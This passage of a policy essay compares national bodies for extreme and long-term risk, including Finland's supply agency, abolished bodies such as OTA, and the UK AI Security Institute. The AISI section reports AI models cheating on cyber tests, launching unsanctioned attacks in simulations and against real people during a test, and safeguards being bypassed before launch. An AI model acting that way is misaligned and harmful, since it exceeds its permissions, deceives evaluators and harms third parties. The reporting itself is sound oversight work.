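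The best evidence of this work's influence is how widely officials have used it. In a 2014 *Foreign Policy* article, the journalist Shane Harris reported that a system designed to give early warning of terrorism and epidemics had spread to planning for budgets, housing and immigration. Ministries evidently found it useful, though it is much harder to say whether their decisions improved.

Singapore entered the Covid-19 pandemic with isolation wards and contact-tracing experience from SARS, and its Covid-19 death rate was low by international standards. But the virus spread quickly through the crowded dormitories where migrant workers lived. By December 2020, tests had found signs of infection in 47% of about 320,000 residents. Charities had complained about conditions in the dormitories for years, so the problem could be found without horizon scanning. Singapore needed an inspector who would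 ask what an epidemic would do there and could insist on changes, which is not a foresight office's job.

The centre does some of the research that Ord wanted from an extreme-risk institute but almost none of the checking. Being close to the prime minister probably gets its papers read, but it also makes public criticism unlikely. The same party has governed Singapore since 1959, so the centre has never gone through a change of government.

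### New Zealand's briefing and its critics

New Zealand's Public Service Act 2020 required the heads of government departments to publish a long-term insights briefing at least every three years, independently of ministers. In August 2025 the prime minister's department and the environment ministry released a draft briefing on the country's resilience to hazards.

*From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* (Boyd and Wilson, 2025) praises the draft for recognising that catastrophes can happen and for preferring early investment to repeated rebuilding. Its main criticism is that the draft covers the major natural hazards and some biological and technological threats, but not nuclear war or most other global catastrophes. New Zealand is remote enough to escape the direct effects of many of these, but it depends on trade. After a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere, ships might stop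 bringing fuel for farm machinery, while a colder climate reduced harvests. New Zealand normally exports food, but it could then struggle to grow and transport enough for itself.

The officials have a partial defence. Boyd and Wilson themselves argue that most global catastrophes would hurt New Zealand by cutting off supplies, and a government could plan for that without naming a cause. But it would still have to decide how much fuel to store, and if no official document mentions a war that could stop imports for years, nobody will ask the Treasury for enough storage to cover that.

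Boyd and Wilson recommend the three lines of defence and either a chief risk officer or a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, an idea they first proposed in 2021. New Zealand already has a Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, who reports to Parliament rather than to ministers and can investigate and publish advice but cannot order anyone to follow it. A commissioner for extreme risks on the same model would resemble Ord's institute, and could publicly criticise a briefing that left out nuclear war. A chief risk officer inside the government would be better placed to get the fuel tanks built. The briefing does neither job, because ministers can read it and take no action.

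A survey that Boyd and Wilson helped run found that 56–63% of New Zealanders supported institutional reforms to manage global catastrophic risks, with majorities across the political spectrum. Respondents could support a new office without paying for it, though, and might feel differently about a tax to fill the tanks. Boyd and Wilson also cite the United States as an example, saying that it has passed the catastrophe act and established dedicated institutions for extreme risks. But the White House pandemic office had been empty for more than four months when their article appeared in November 2025.

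### Finland's warehouses

Many specialists consider Finland one of the best-prepared countries in Europe, and it has no government chief risk officer. Many organisations share the work. The Security Committee brings together the most senior civil servants from the ministries and the heads of bodies such as the armed forces. It coordinates their preparations but does not command them. It also drafts a national strategy that lists the functions society must keep going in any crisis and assigns tasks to each ministry. Since 1961 the state has run national defence courses, where politicians, executives, journalists and officials spend several weeks learning how the system works and getting to know one another. Parliament's Committee for the Future deals with longer-term questions.

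The National Emergency Supply Agency keeps reserves of grain, fuel and medical goods, and helps companies in important industries plan together for disruption. A small levy on energy pays for this through a fund outside the ordinary state budget, so ministers do not have to weigh stockpiles against other spending, such as schools, every year.

In March 2020, when other European governments were competing to buy masks, the agency opened its stores of protective equipment to Finnish hospitals. Many of the masks were years old but still usable. But when the agency had to buy more, it agreed to spend millions of euros with suppliers it had not checked properly. A large delivery was unfit for hospitals, and the agency's chief executive resigned in April.

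Sharing the work so widely also left some doubt about who was in charge. That spring President Sauli Niinistö suggested a small group to coordinate the response, which Finns came to call the "fist", but the government rejected the idea. A committee of equals can agree in advance who will store the grain, but it is less suited to settling disputes during an emergency. The system also does much more to cope with shortages than to prevent disasters.

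### A duty to assess without a duty to act

The American assessment has had some value. It gathered scattered evidence in one public document, which researchers as far away as New Zealand use in their own arguments. But it didn't require anyone to act, and Michael Power's point that chief risk officers can reassure people without changing anything applies to such a report too. New Zealand's briefings have the same weakness, and officials can also choose a scope that avoids the most alarming subjects.

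The Finnish masks were in the warehouse because an agency had the job of keeping them there and a steady income to pay for it. Congress could take a small step in this direction by requiring a named official to reply to each recommendation in the assessment within six months, much as British ministers have to answer the Climate Change Committee. But this might not be enough. The pandemic office had a duty to coordinate agencies, and it disappeared for a year without any obvious penalty for the White House. A duty to act probably also needs an outsider who can complain when nobody carries it out, and funding that continues unless somebody decides to stop it.

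It is hard to say how far any of these arrangements would work elsewhere, and differences in size are only part of the reason. Finland, New Zealand and Singapore each have between five and a little over six million people, yet their arrangements are quite different. Finland has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, which invaded it in 1939, so Finns accept conscription and stockpiles that New Zealanders might think excessive. Coordination is more urgent in Singapore because it imports more than 90% of its food, and easier because it has a single level of government.

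The United States has about 340 million people, 50 states with their own emergency powers and a new set of senior officials whenever the presidency changes hands. It also has thousands of nuclear warheads and most of the leading AI companies, so it could prevent some catastrophes that the three smaller countries could only try to survive. New Zealand can sensibly focus mostly on fuel and food, but the United States would be wrong to do the same. Britain is somewhere in between. It could copy Finland's levy and warehouses, but it has nuclear weapons, a large biotechnology industry and some influence over AI developers, so it would still need somebody to work on prevention.

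## Why were some earlier long-term bodies abolished while others survived?

Anyone doing that work would have to continue through many changes of government, which several earlier bodies with long-term duties failed to do. A common explanation is that politicians close powerful bodies and tolerate weak ones. Two academics gave a version of this explanation in evidence for the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), the Welsh parliament's review of its law on future generations. Their example was an Israeli commissioner who could delay bills and whose post lasted a single term.

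The table compares five bodies. Three closed or lost their independence, and two still exist.

| Body | Main powers | Staff and yearly budget | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995 | Studied technology for congressional committees | 190; $22 million | Congress stopped its funding |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations, 2001–2006 | Reviewed bills, could delay them and could propose new ones | Up to four, plus the commissioner; about €400,000 | Parliament left the post empty, then abolished it in 2010 |
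| Hungary's commissioner for future generations, 2008–2011 | Investigated complaints and could suspend some official rules | 35; 160 million forints (under €1 million) | Became a deputy in a general ombudsman's office |
| Finland's Committee for the Future, since 1993 | Replies to the government's report on the future and studies technology | 17 MPs and four officials; about €70,000 for research | Permanent since 2000 |
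| Welsh future-generations commissioner, since 2016 | Advises and reviews public bodies, which must reply | 27; about £1.6 million | Second commissioner in office |

### How three of them ended

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) gave Congress its own experts on science and technology, but it could not give orders. Committees requested its studies, and its staff gave each finished report to Congress and the public at the same time, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* Its reports only occasionally had an obvious effect on Congress. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* credits one study with preparing the way for a law on medical care for Gulf War veterans exposed to hazardous materials, which passed in 1998, three years after Congress closed OTA.

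The Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to balance the budget. The following March, Senator Connie Mack, who chaired the subcommittee that funds Congress's own agencies, said he intended to end funding for the Office of Technology Assessment, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995). The House preferred to give the Congressional Research Service, which already wrote briefings for members, $15 million to take over the work. In July a Senate amendment to save the office failed 54 to 45. Negotiators from the two houses then agreed to close it, as COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reported.

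The stated reason for abolishing OTA was to save $22 million a year, and some members also thought it duplicated studies available elsewhere. The saving was trivial compared with federal spending of about $1.5 trillion that year. But the Republicans had promised to cut Congress's own staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Office of Technology Assessment*, and OTA was much smaller than Congress's other research agencies. Robert Filner, a former Democratic congressman who had taught the history of science, said the Republican leader Newt Gingrich "had to cut something" and OTA "didn't have much political support".

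Some Republicans also resented OTA for doubting President Reagan's plan for missile defence in space. A 1984 paper for the office had concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to be the basis of national policy. OTA may have lost some defenders as a result, but the paper was eleven years old when the office closed, and other Republicans admired OTA. One of them, Amo Houghton, paid tribute to its staff in the Congressional Record the day before the closure (Houghton (1995), in *In Memoriam*). Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so the office still exists in law, much as the White House pandemic office did after its staff left.

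Israel's parliament, the Knesset, ended its commission by not filling a vacancy. The law let the commissioner see almost every bill and tell the Speaker which ones would affect future generations. The committee handling such a bill then had to invite him to present a written evaluation, and he could decide how long he needed to prepare it. *Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann, 2026) describes this as equivalent to a temporary veto. The threat of delay was greatest when a bill affecting the budget had to pass by a deadline.

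Shlomo Shoham, a former judge and the only person to hold the post, mostly avoided using this power because he did not want to provoke the Knesset. But he informally threatened to use it to speed up a law that brought disabled children into ordinary schools. His office launched 166 legislative initiatives in five years, and 93 succeeded. Some of those would probably have passed without him, but 93 is still remarkable for an office with at most four staff.

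Shoham's term ended in 2006. The Knesset never appointed a successor, though the law required it to, and it formally abolished the post in 2010. A comparative review by the Knesset's research centre, quoted by the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, gave two reasons: the cost, and members' feeling that the commission had "too much authority to interfere in their work". One member complained that it had mixed facts with moral judgements and taken over part of parliament's role. The second reason is easier to believe, given how little the office cost. It is also a reasonable complaint, since voters could not remove an official who could delay their representatives' bills.

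Hungary's commissioner had even stronger powers, though mainly over the environment. He could demand confidential information from companies and ministries, enter sites where irreversible damage was imminent, and suspend harmful administrative rules until their legality had been reviewed. Public bodies and companies had 30 days to answer his recommendations. Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, took office in May 2008, and his staff dealt with 422 complaints in the first 18 months. They stopped a planning change in Budapest's 15th district that would have covered more land with buildings and increased pollution.

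In 2010 Viktor Orbán's coalition won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to replace the constitution. Hungary then had four parliamentary commissioners, for civil rights, minority rights, privacy and future generations. In January 2012 a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights took over, with deputies for future generations and national minorities, according to the Library of the Hungarian Parliament's *The State Audit Office*. The deputy for future generations formally kept most of the old duties but needs the commissioner's agreement to carry them out. Sándor Fülöp, who had been the commissioner for future generations, resigned in 2012.

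The reform that took independence from Fülöp's office did the same to the commissioner for minority rights, so Fülöp's powers over the environment cannot be the whole explanation. Revenge may have played a part, since he had clashed with a wealthy supporter of the government. The reform covered all four commissioners, so the government never had to make a public case against his office in particular.

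### The two that lasted

Finland's Committee for the Future grew out of an economic crisis. The collapse of the Soviet Union had badly damaged the Finnish economy, and in 1992 Parliament asked the government for a report on the country's long-term future. Parliament set up a temporary committee to reply to the report, did the same for the next one, and made the committee permanent in 2000.

The government now submits such a report once in each parliamentary term. The committee studies it and may propose resolutions. If Parliament passes them, they formally bind the government, and ministers must report every year on what they have done. Rose and Hoffmann find that in practice the committee rarely proposes anything specific enough to challenge ministers, and that it replies so late in the term that it has little time to influence the government of the day.

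It is therefore hard to name a decision that the committee changed. Rose and Hoffmann think its greatest achievement is promoting long-range planning across the Finnish state and giving it democratic backing. Ministries now aim to publish their own assessments of the future about six months before each election, so that parties can use them when writing their programmes. Two of the committee's long-serving members later became prime minister, which may have done more for long-term thinking than any of its reports.

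The Welsh commissioner has a larger staff and a more demanding job. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires 56 public bodies, including government departments, to set long-term objectives and take all reasonable steps to meet them. The commissioner advises these bodies and monitors their progress. Section 20 also lets the commissioner formally review a public body, which must take part, provide evidence and reply to the recommendations. The body can reject a recommendation if it gives a good reason, or choose another course of action.

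The commissioner cannot overturn a decision, fine anyone or take a public body to court. Derek Walker, commissioner since 2023, told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that this was "the weakest type of Commissioner role". By March 2026 there had been only two section 20 reviews, both under his predecessor, Sophie Howe. She said that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough. A third review, Project Ynni (Welsh for "energy"), appears to have followed later that year.

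Howe's best-known intervention was to publicly oppose a new stretch of motorway around Newport, which required no formal power. The first minister cancelled the motorway in 2019, but he gave its cost and environmental damage as his reasons, so he might have done the same without her. A smaller example is more relevant to extreme risks. All 13 boards that coordinate local public services are now working on climate risk assessments, up from half before Walker's 2025 report, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026). This is the office's account of its own success, but outsiders could easily check it.

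Independent reviewers have been less impressed by the Act as a whole. Audit Wales' *No time to lose* (2025) found that the Act had influenced planning and everyday decisions but was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Some public bodies had given it little or no explicit thought, and the health service had much more to do. When the auditors checked four new regional committees in 2023, only two had published their objectives by the legal deadline. The Auditor General asked for a review of the Act in 2020 and was still calling for one in 2025.

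The Senedd committee reached a similar conclusion in March 2026. Witnesses were fairly evenly split on whether the commissioner needed more power. Some said the Act's enforcement powers were too weak, while others feared that if the commissioner had more power, public bodies would stop asking for advice and concentrate on avoiding penalties. As a compromise, the committee proposed letting the commissioner challenge a decision in court if it was contrary to the Act.

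The committee was more worried about money. Ministers set the commissioner's budget, and one witness pointed out that an office with £1.6 million a year was trying to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. The office used to pay for section 20 reviews out of its reserves, but it can no longer keep any because accounting rules have changed. Ministers could therefore prevent an investigation by not paying for it. The committee wants the Senedd to take over both the appointment and the funding by early 2029, in time for the next commissioner.

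The Welsh post first faced a change of ruling party in May 2026, when Labour lost an election after 27 years in power (Price, 2026, *Reform accused of ‘betraying’ voters after backing ex-deputy first minister as Llywydd*). Walker stayed on under the new Plaid Cymru first minister and welcomed that some of the new government's commitments matched his recommendations (Walker, 2026, *A Warning from the Future*). This was a fairly gentle test, and a government that had campaigned against the Act would be a much harder one.

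### Does power provoke abolition?

The two bodies that could delay or suspend other people's decisions, in Israel and Hungary, both lost their independence within about five years. Israel fits the theory that these powers provoked opposition, because members of the Knesset said they objected to the commission's authority. Hungary fits less well, and OTA does not fit at all, because it was abolished without having such powers.

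Britain's Sustainable Development Commission is another case against the theory. It was an advisory body, and the government that took office in 2010 stopped funding it. The Welsh government responded by appointing the body's former Welsh member as its own commissioner, the first step towards the present office.

Some powerful bodies have also survived. The Welsh Language Commissioner can set and enforce legal standards, which makes it one of the strongest types of commissioner in Wales. Those powers may have been why ministers proposed abolishing the post in 2017, but opposition from language campaigners led them to drop the plan in 2019.

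Malta's Guardian of Future Generations supports the other half of the theory, that weakness helps a body survive. The Guardian is a five-member commission with a budget of €70,000 a year. All its members resigned in April 2015 because they lacked the resources to do the job, and the government did not replace them until December 2016. The commission still exists, probably because it has never caused enough trouble to make anyone want to close it.

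With so few cases, the pattern could easily be a coincidence. Three of the five bodies in the table came to an end. If power made no difference, the chance that both of the strongest would be among those three is:

*3/5 × 2/4 = 30%*

Adding the Sustainable Development Commission and the Maltese Guardian hardly changes this, because 4/7 × 3/6 is about 29%. The calculation also treats the cases as a random sample, but they aren't one, because researchers are more likely to write about a body that had unusual powers or a dramatic end than about one that quietly disappeared.

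The result also depends on how we classify each case and when we make the comparison. Rose and Hoffmann list the Hungarian office as existing "since 2008", because the deputy still has the title. If we count it as a survivor, one of the two powerful bodies survived. OTA lasted 23 years, more than twice as long as the Welsh office has so far, and a comparison made in the early 1980s would have counted it as a survivor.

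### Other explanations

The closures match changes of party control better than they match how much power the bodies had. Congress closed OTA within a year of a Republican landslide, Hungary's reform followed Orbán's victory, and a newly elected Knesset failed to replace Shoham. A new majority has no reason to feel attached to its predecessors' projects. But Finland has changed governments many times since 1993 without closing its committee, so an election seems to give a new majority the opportunity to close a body but not the motive.

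Cost was part of the official case against both OTA and the Israeli commission, but neither cost enough to matter to a national budget. The cost argument probably works best when few people will object to the cut. Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, described OTA as widely praised but little known to the public. Many of the committee chairs who had used its reports were Democrats who had just lost those posts.

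Members of Parliament would lose most if the Finnish committee were abolished. The parties share out its 17 seats, so closing it would take positions from their own colleagues. OTA's board gave twelve members of Congress a similar interest in keeping the agency, but OTA had 190 staff, while the Finnish committee has almost none. That made OTA a much more attractive target for a party that had promised cuts.

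Supporters outside parliament may not be enough to save a body from abolition. A campaigning group was largely responsible for the creation of the Hungarian office, and hundreds of people had brought complaints to it, but they could not stop a government with two-thirds of the seats from abolishing it.

Dependence on one person partly explains why Israel's commission was abolished. A single member of a small liberal party had championed it, and Shoham was its only commissioner, so members may have found it hard to separate the post from the man. Hungary's office also lost an important ally when President László Sólyom left office in 2010. This doesn't explain the closure of OTA, which had several directors. The Welsh office survived its first change of commissioner in 2023, when Walker replaced Howe.

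The most likely account combines these explanations. A new majority gets the chance to close a body and does so if few legislators will defend it. A body's power to obstruct gives the majority another reason to close it, and in Israel this may have been the decisive reason.

### What helps a body last

Several design features make a long-term body harder to abolish. If it has constitutional status, opponents usually need more than a simple majority to remove it. Long terms for members, ideally staggered, stop one government from choosing them all. Funding fixed for several years protects the body from a single hostile budget, and cross-party appointment gives more than one party a reason to trust it. Requiring the government to respond to the body's advice makes it harder to ignore, but not harder to abolish.

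| Body | Constitutional status | Long or staggered terms | Multi-year funding | Cross-party appointment | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | No | Six years for the director | No | Yes, through a board split equally between the parties | No |
| Israel | No | Five years, one postholder | No | Partly: a parliamentary committee proposed candidates and the Speaker chose | Partly: committees had to hear the commissioner |
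| Hungary, until 2012 | Indirectly, through a right to a healthy environment | Six years, one postholder | No, but a separate line in the budget | Yes, by a two-thirds vote | Yes, within 30 days |
| Finland | No, but in Parliament's rules of procedure | No, members change at elections | No | Yes, parties share the seats | Yes, on resolutions Parliament has passed |
| Wales | No | Seven years, one postholder | No | No, ministers appoint | Yes, with published reasons |

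These protections do not explain the outcomes very well. Hungary's commissioner had some of the strongest protections and still lost his independence, while the Welsh commissioner has survived with few. Protections may still help, since the Welsh office spent its first ten years under the party that created it and has not needed much protection yet.

The closures also show how opponents can bypass safeguards. OTA had a statute and a cross-party board, but Congress had to approve its funding every year and stopped doing so. Multi-year funding might have kept it open past 1995, when the new majority most wanted a visible cut. The Israeli law required an appointment but set no penalty for failing to make one. A clause keeping the old commissioner in office until a successor took over would have prevented the vacancy, although the Knesset could have repealed that clause, like the rest of the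 law, by a simple majority.

A board is safer than a single commissioner in this respect, because only a board can have staggered terms. The seven governors of the US Federal Reserve, for example, serve 14-year terms, and one term ends every two years. If a government refuses to fill one seat, the other members can carry on working. But nobody on a board is personally answerable for the results, which was a serious weakness of risk management in banks.

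Hungary shows the risk of relying on a constitution. The new constitution mentions the interests of future generations, so the deputy's title is probably harder to abolish than Fülöp's post was, but it does not give the deputy the independence that made the post useful. Law from outside the country can sometimes protect independence better. The same reform cut short the term of Hungary's privacy commissioner, and in 2014 the European Union's highest court ruled that this had broken EU law, which requires data-protection authorities to be independent. EU law gave the commissioner for future generations no such protection.

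The Israeli case is a reason not to give an extreme-risk institute any power to delay legislation. Rights to information and to a published reply would let it expose a bad plan without blocking a bill. It would also need defenders inside Parliament. In Wales, Walker called on the Senedd before the May 2026 election to set up its own Committee for the Future, modelled partly on Finland's, as Business News Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner Calls for 'Committee for the Future'* reported. His stated aim was better scrutiny, but such a committee would also give his office allies with votes.

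Survival alone is a poor measure of success. Shoham's commission probably achieved more in five years than Malta's Guardian has in fourteen. A body that must choose between annoying powerful people and doing nothing useful should annoy them, even if it risks being abolished.

For extreme risks, though, closing a body early does more harm than in most fields, because the danger may arrive after the experts have gone. In 1993 OTA estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax spores released upwind of Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. When letters containing anthrax reached Senate offices in October 2001, OTA had been closed for six years. Other agencies had expertise in anthrax, and OTA might not have made much difference to the response. But Congress soon decided that it needed this kind of work again. According to Sargent (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*,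 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, began producing technology assessments in 2002 and had completed 16 by 2019. OTA, by comparison, had published about 50 reports and papers a year. In May 2025, the Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported, 34 House Democrats backed a request for $6 million to revive OTA, a little over a quarter of what it had cost thirty years earlier, before allowing for inflation.

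## Have AI security institutes become the bodies that were proposed?

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment to save $22 million a year. Britain now spends about four times that, before allowing for inflation, on the AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies only AI. AISI tests advanced AI models, often before companies release them, and researches ways to make them safer. It has far more money and technical skill than the extreme-risk institute Ord proposed in 2021, but it examines companies' products, while Ord's institute would have examined the government's preparations. AISI most resembles another part of his plan, a six-person team that would have tracked what AI systems can do.

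### A laboratory inside a ministry

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that companies' own safety research followed no common standard, and that only governments could run tests involving very sensitive knowledge. For example, a tester has to know what working advice about a biological weapon looks like to judge whether a model's advice would work.

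In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or free speech. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the turn towards defence and national security, where AI systems carry serious risks of their own. The institute changed less than its new name suggests. Peter Kyle's *Letter AI Security Institute*, written when he was technology secretary, warned that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists recent studies of political persuasion, flattery by chatbots and whether models would sabotage safety research.

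AISI has no founding statute, so ministers could merge or close it as easily as they can reorganise a department. Its website describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Andy Burnham's government has decided to replace with a larger ministry for business, science and trade. Lord Tarassenko told peers that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which he called "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models", Computer Weekly reported.

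The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. DSIT reports that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. The institute Ord proposed would have had 13 staff and about £1 million a year.

Most job offers to AISI's specialists are for between £65,000 and £145,000, including a technical allowance on top of basic salary. Some posts fall outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff. Ord's figures now look much too low for this field. The highest-paid specialists earn nearly three times what he budgeted for an AI expert, and almost as much as some permanent secretaries did when he wrote his plan.

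### The 32-step test

AISI's 2026 work on cyberattacks is a good example of what this money can buy. Its researchers built The Last Ones, a simulation of a small company's network. A model starts with access to part of the network and has to complete 32 steps to take control of all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The researchers record how far each attempt gets, so they can see progress before any model finishes.

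Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By December, two models had solved a harder simulation, Zero Energy.

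| Test | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (average of 16 steps out of 32) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 (average of 22 steps) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that ran to completion |
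| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The two versions of Mythos Preview may differ less than the table suggests. If they were equally good, a gap of three or more successes in ten would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The December results are less likely to be luck, since a model that normally succeeded three times in four would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

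The Last Ones had no active defenders and did not penalise models for setting off alarms, so AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. Zero Energy was meant to be more realistic. It has stronger security and no deliberately planted route in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Building it took five months, with help from a security firm and a review by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*), but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both did. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run cost $168.

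These results also need qualification. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, though no passwords. The researchers had also switched off the safeguards that members of the public would face. A real attacker would have to get round those safeguards, break into the network and avoid its security staff.

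The government used the results mainly to warn people. In April AISI advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep proper logs. In December the NCSC told them to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that Burnham received the December findings before he spoke publicly about AI on 30 November. That day he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He had also spoken to the heads of AI companies and was dealing with a cyberattack on a government department, so the tests were probably one influence among several.

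It is harder to show that the tests changed what developers did. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability when it launched the model in November, and AISI's results supported that rating. Independent confirmation is useful because companies have commercial reasons to overstate how safe, or sometimes how powerful, their products are. OpenAI said that the public version had stricter safeguards, but AISI could not have insisted on them.

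In a June 2026 debate published by Westminster Brief, a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before launch, and that Anthropic had launched them anyway. Anthropic may have repaired some of these weaknesses first, but it was not obliged to. The peer wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay or prevent a launch.

### How it compares with the 2021 proposal

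| | Proposed extreme-risk institute | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Range of risks | AI, biosecurity, climate, defence, the grid and government risk management | AI, including its use in cyberattacks, biology and persuasion |
| Legal independence | A separate legal entity that could raise its own money | Part of a ministry |
| Right to publish | Its own report with each National Security Risk Assessment and spending review | Publishes often, but with no legal right to do so |
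| Power to audit government | Would choose ministries and test their preparations | None |
| Power over companies | None proposed | None, though many companies cooperate |

The biggest difference between AISI and Ord's proposed institute is that AISI has no power to audit government. In late November 2026 a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). AISI had been warning since April that AI could attack weakly defended networks, but it had no authority to check whether the department had acted on its warnings. Ord's institute could have chosen to inspect the department and reported problems such as backup systems that did not work. Nobody can say yet whether an inspection would have helped, because the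 government has not explained how the attackers got in.

AISI's record on publication is better than its legal position would suggest. It has reported cheating by models in all its cyber capability tests, and that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. But it keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals. Outsiders can't tell how much of it protects the public rather than AISI's relationships with companies.

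AISI also doesn't have the final say over what it publishes. In November its two directors warned Burnham, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The letter is public because Burnham asked AISI to release it. A prime minister who disliked the warning could presumably have kept it private. The Office for Budget Responsibility, by contrast, has a legal duty to publish its forecasts.

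AISI's safety record also needs outside scrutiny. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later published an investigation of why one of the models, Mythos 5, did this, and described changes to its security. Many organisations would have been less open. But laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have outside inspectors, and a laboratory that runs dangerous AI models probably should too.

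The Commons Business and Trade Committee complained to Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when MPs were away. A statute could settle this by requiring the institute to report annually and appear regularly before a committee.

### Seventeen days without access

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes this as a reliance on goodwill that only legislation could change. Ministers have been reluctant to legislate. Asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, a minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

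The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American officials had tested them. An American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already declined to supply its Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as one of two refusals by Anthropic within a month.

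The interruption lasted 17 days. The American government then dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and in November AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. De Zoete had told a parliamentary committee that AISI could still test enough models to follow the industry's main advances, citing its test of GPT-6 Astra. That was a fair defence of AISI's research, but a model it didn't test could still be dangerous.

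A British law could require companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain. This would protect AISI's access to models if a company found testing inconvenient. It would help much less in a case like Mythos 5.1, because Britain has little power over a model that an American company supplies only to American organisations. If the White House forbade a company to share a model, the company would almost certainly stay out of the British market rather than break the order. For the most sensitive models, Britain therefore needs an agreement with the American government at least as much as it needs a law.

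A law that let AISI stop a launch would give companies a reason to be less open with it. They now show its researchers unfinished models partly because the researchers cannot punish them for what they find. If the researchers could block a product worth billions of pounds, the company's lawyers would probably attend every meeting. Aviation deals with this by letting accident investigators demand evidence while a separate regulator decides whether aircraft may fly. AISI could likewise have a legal right to test models, while a regulator made decisions about launches and had to publish its reasons if it ignored a serious finding.

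Testing before release may also come too late for some dangers. Burnham is worried about AI that builds better AI with little human involvement, and a company could use such AI privately for months before it had anything to sell. AISI says it has privileged access to companies' development methods, though The Star reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. Companies may differ in what they share. Either way, AISI could not assess this risk adequately with access only to finished models.

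### Hiring from the companies it tests

AISI needs people who understand the most advanced models, and most such people have worked for the companies that make them. Between them, its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team and has served as the prime minister's AI adviser. The Star reports that many staff gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars to join.

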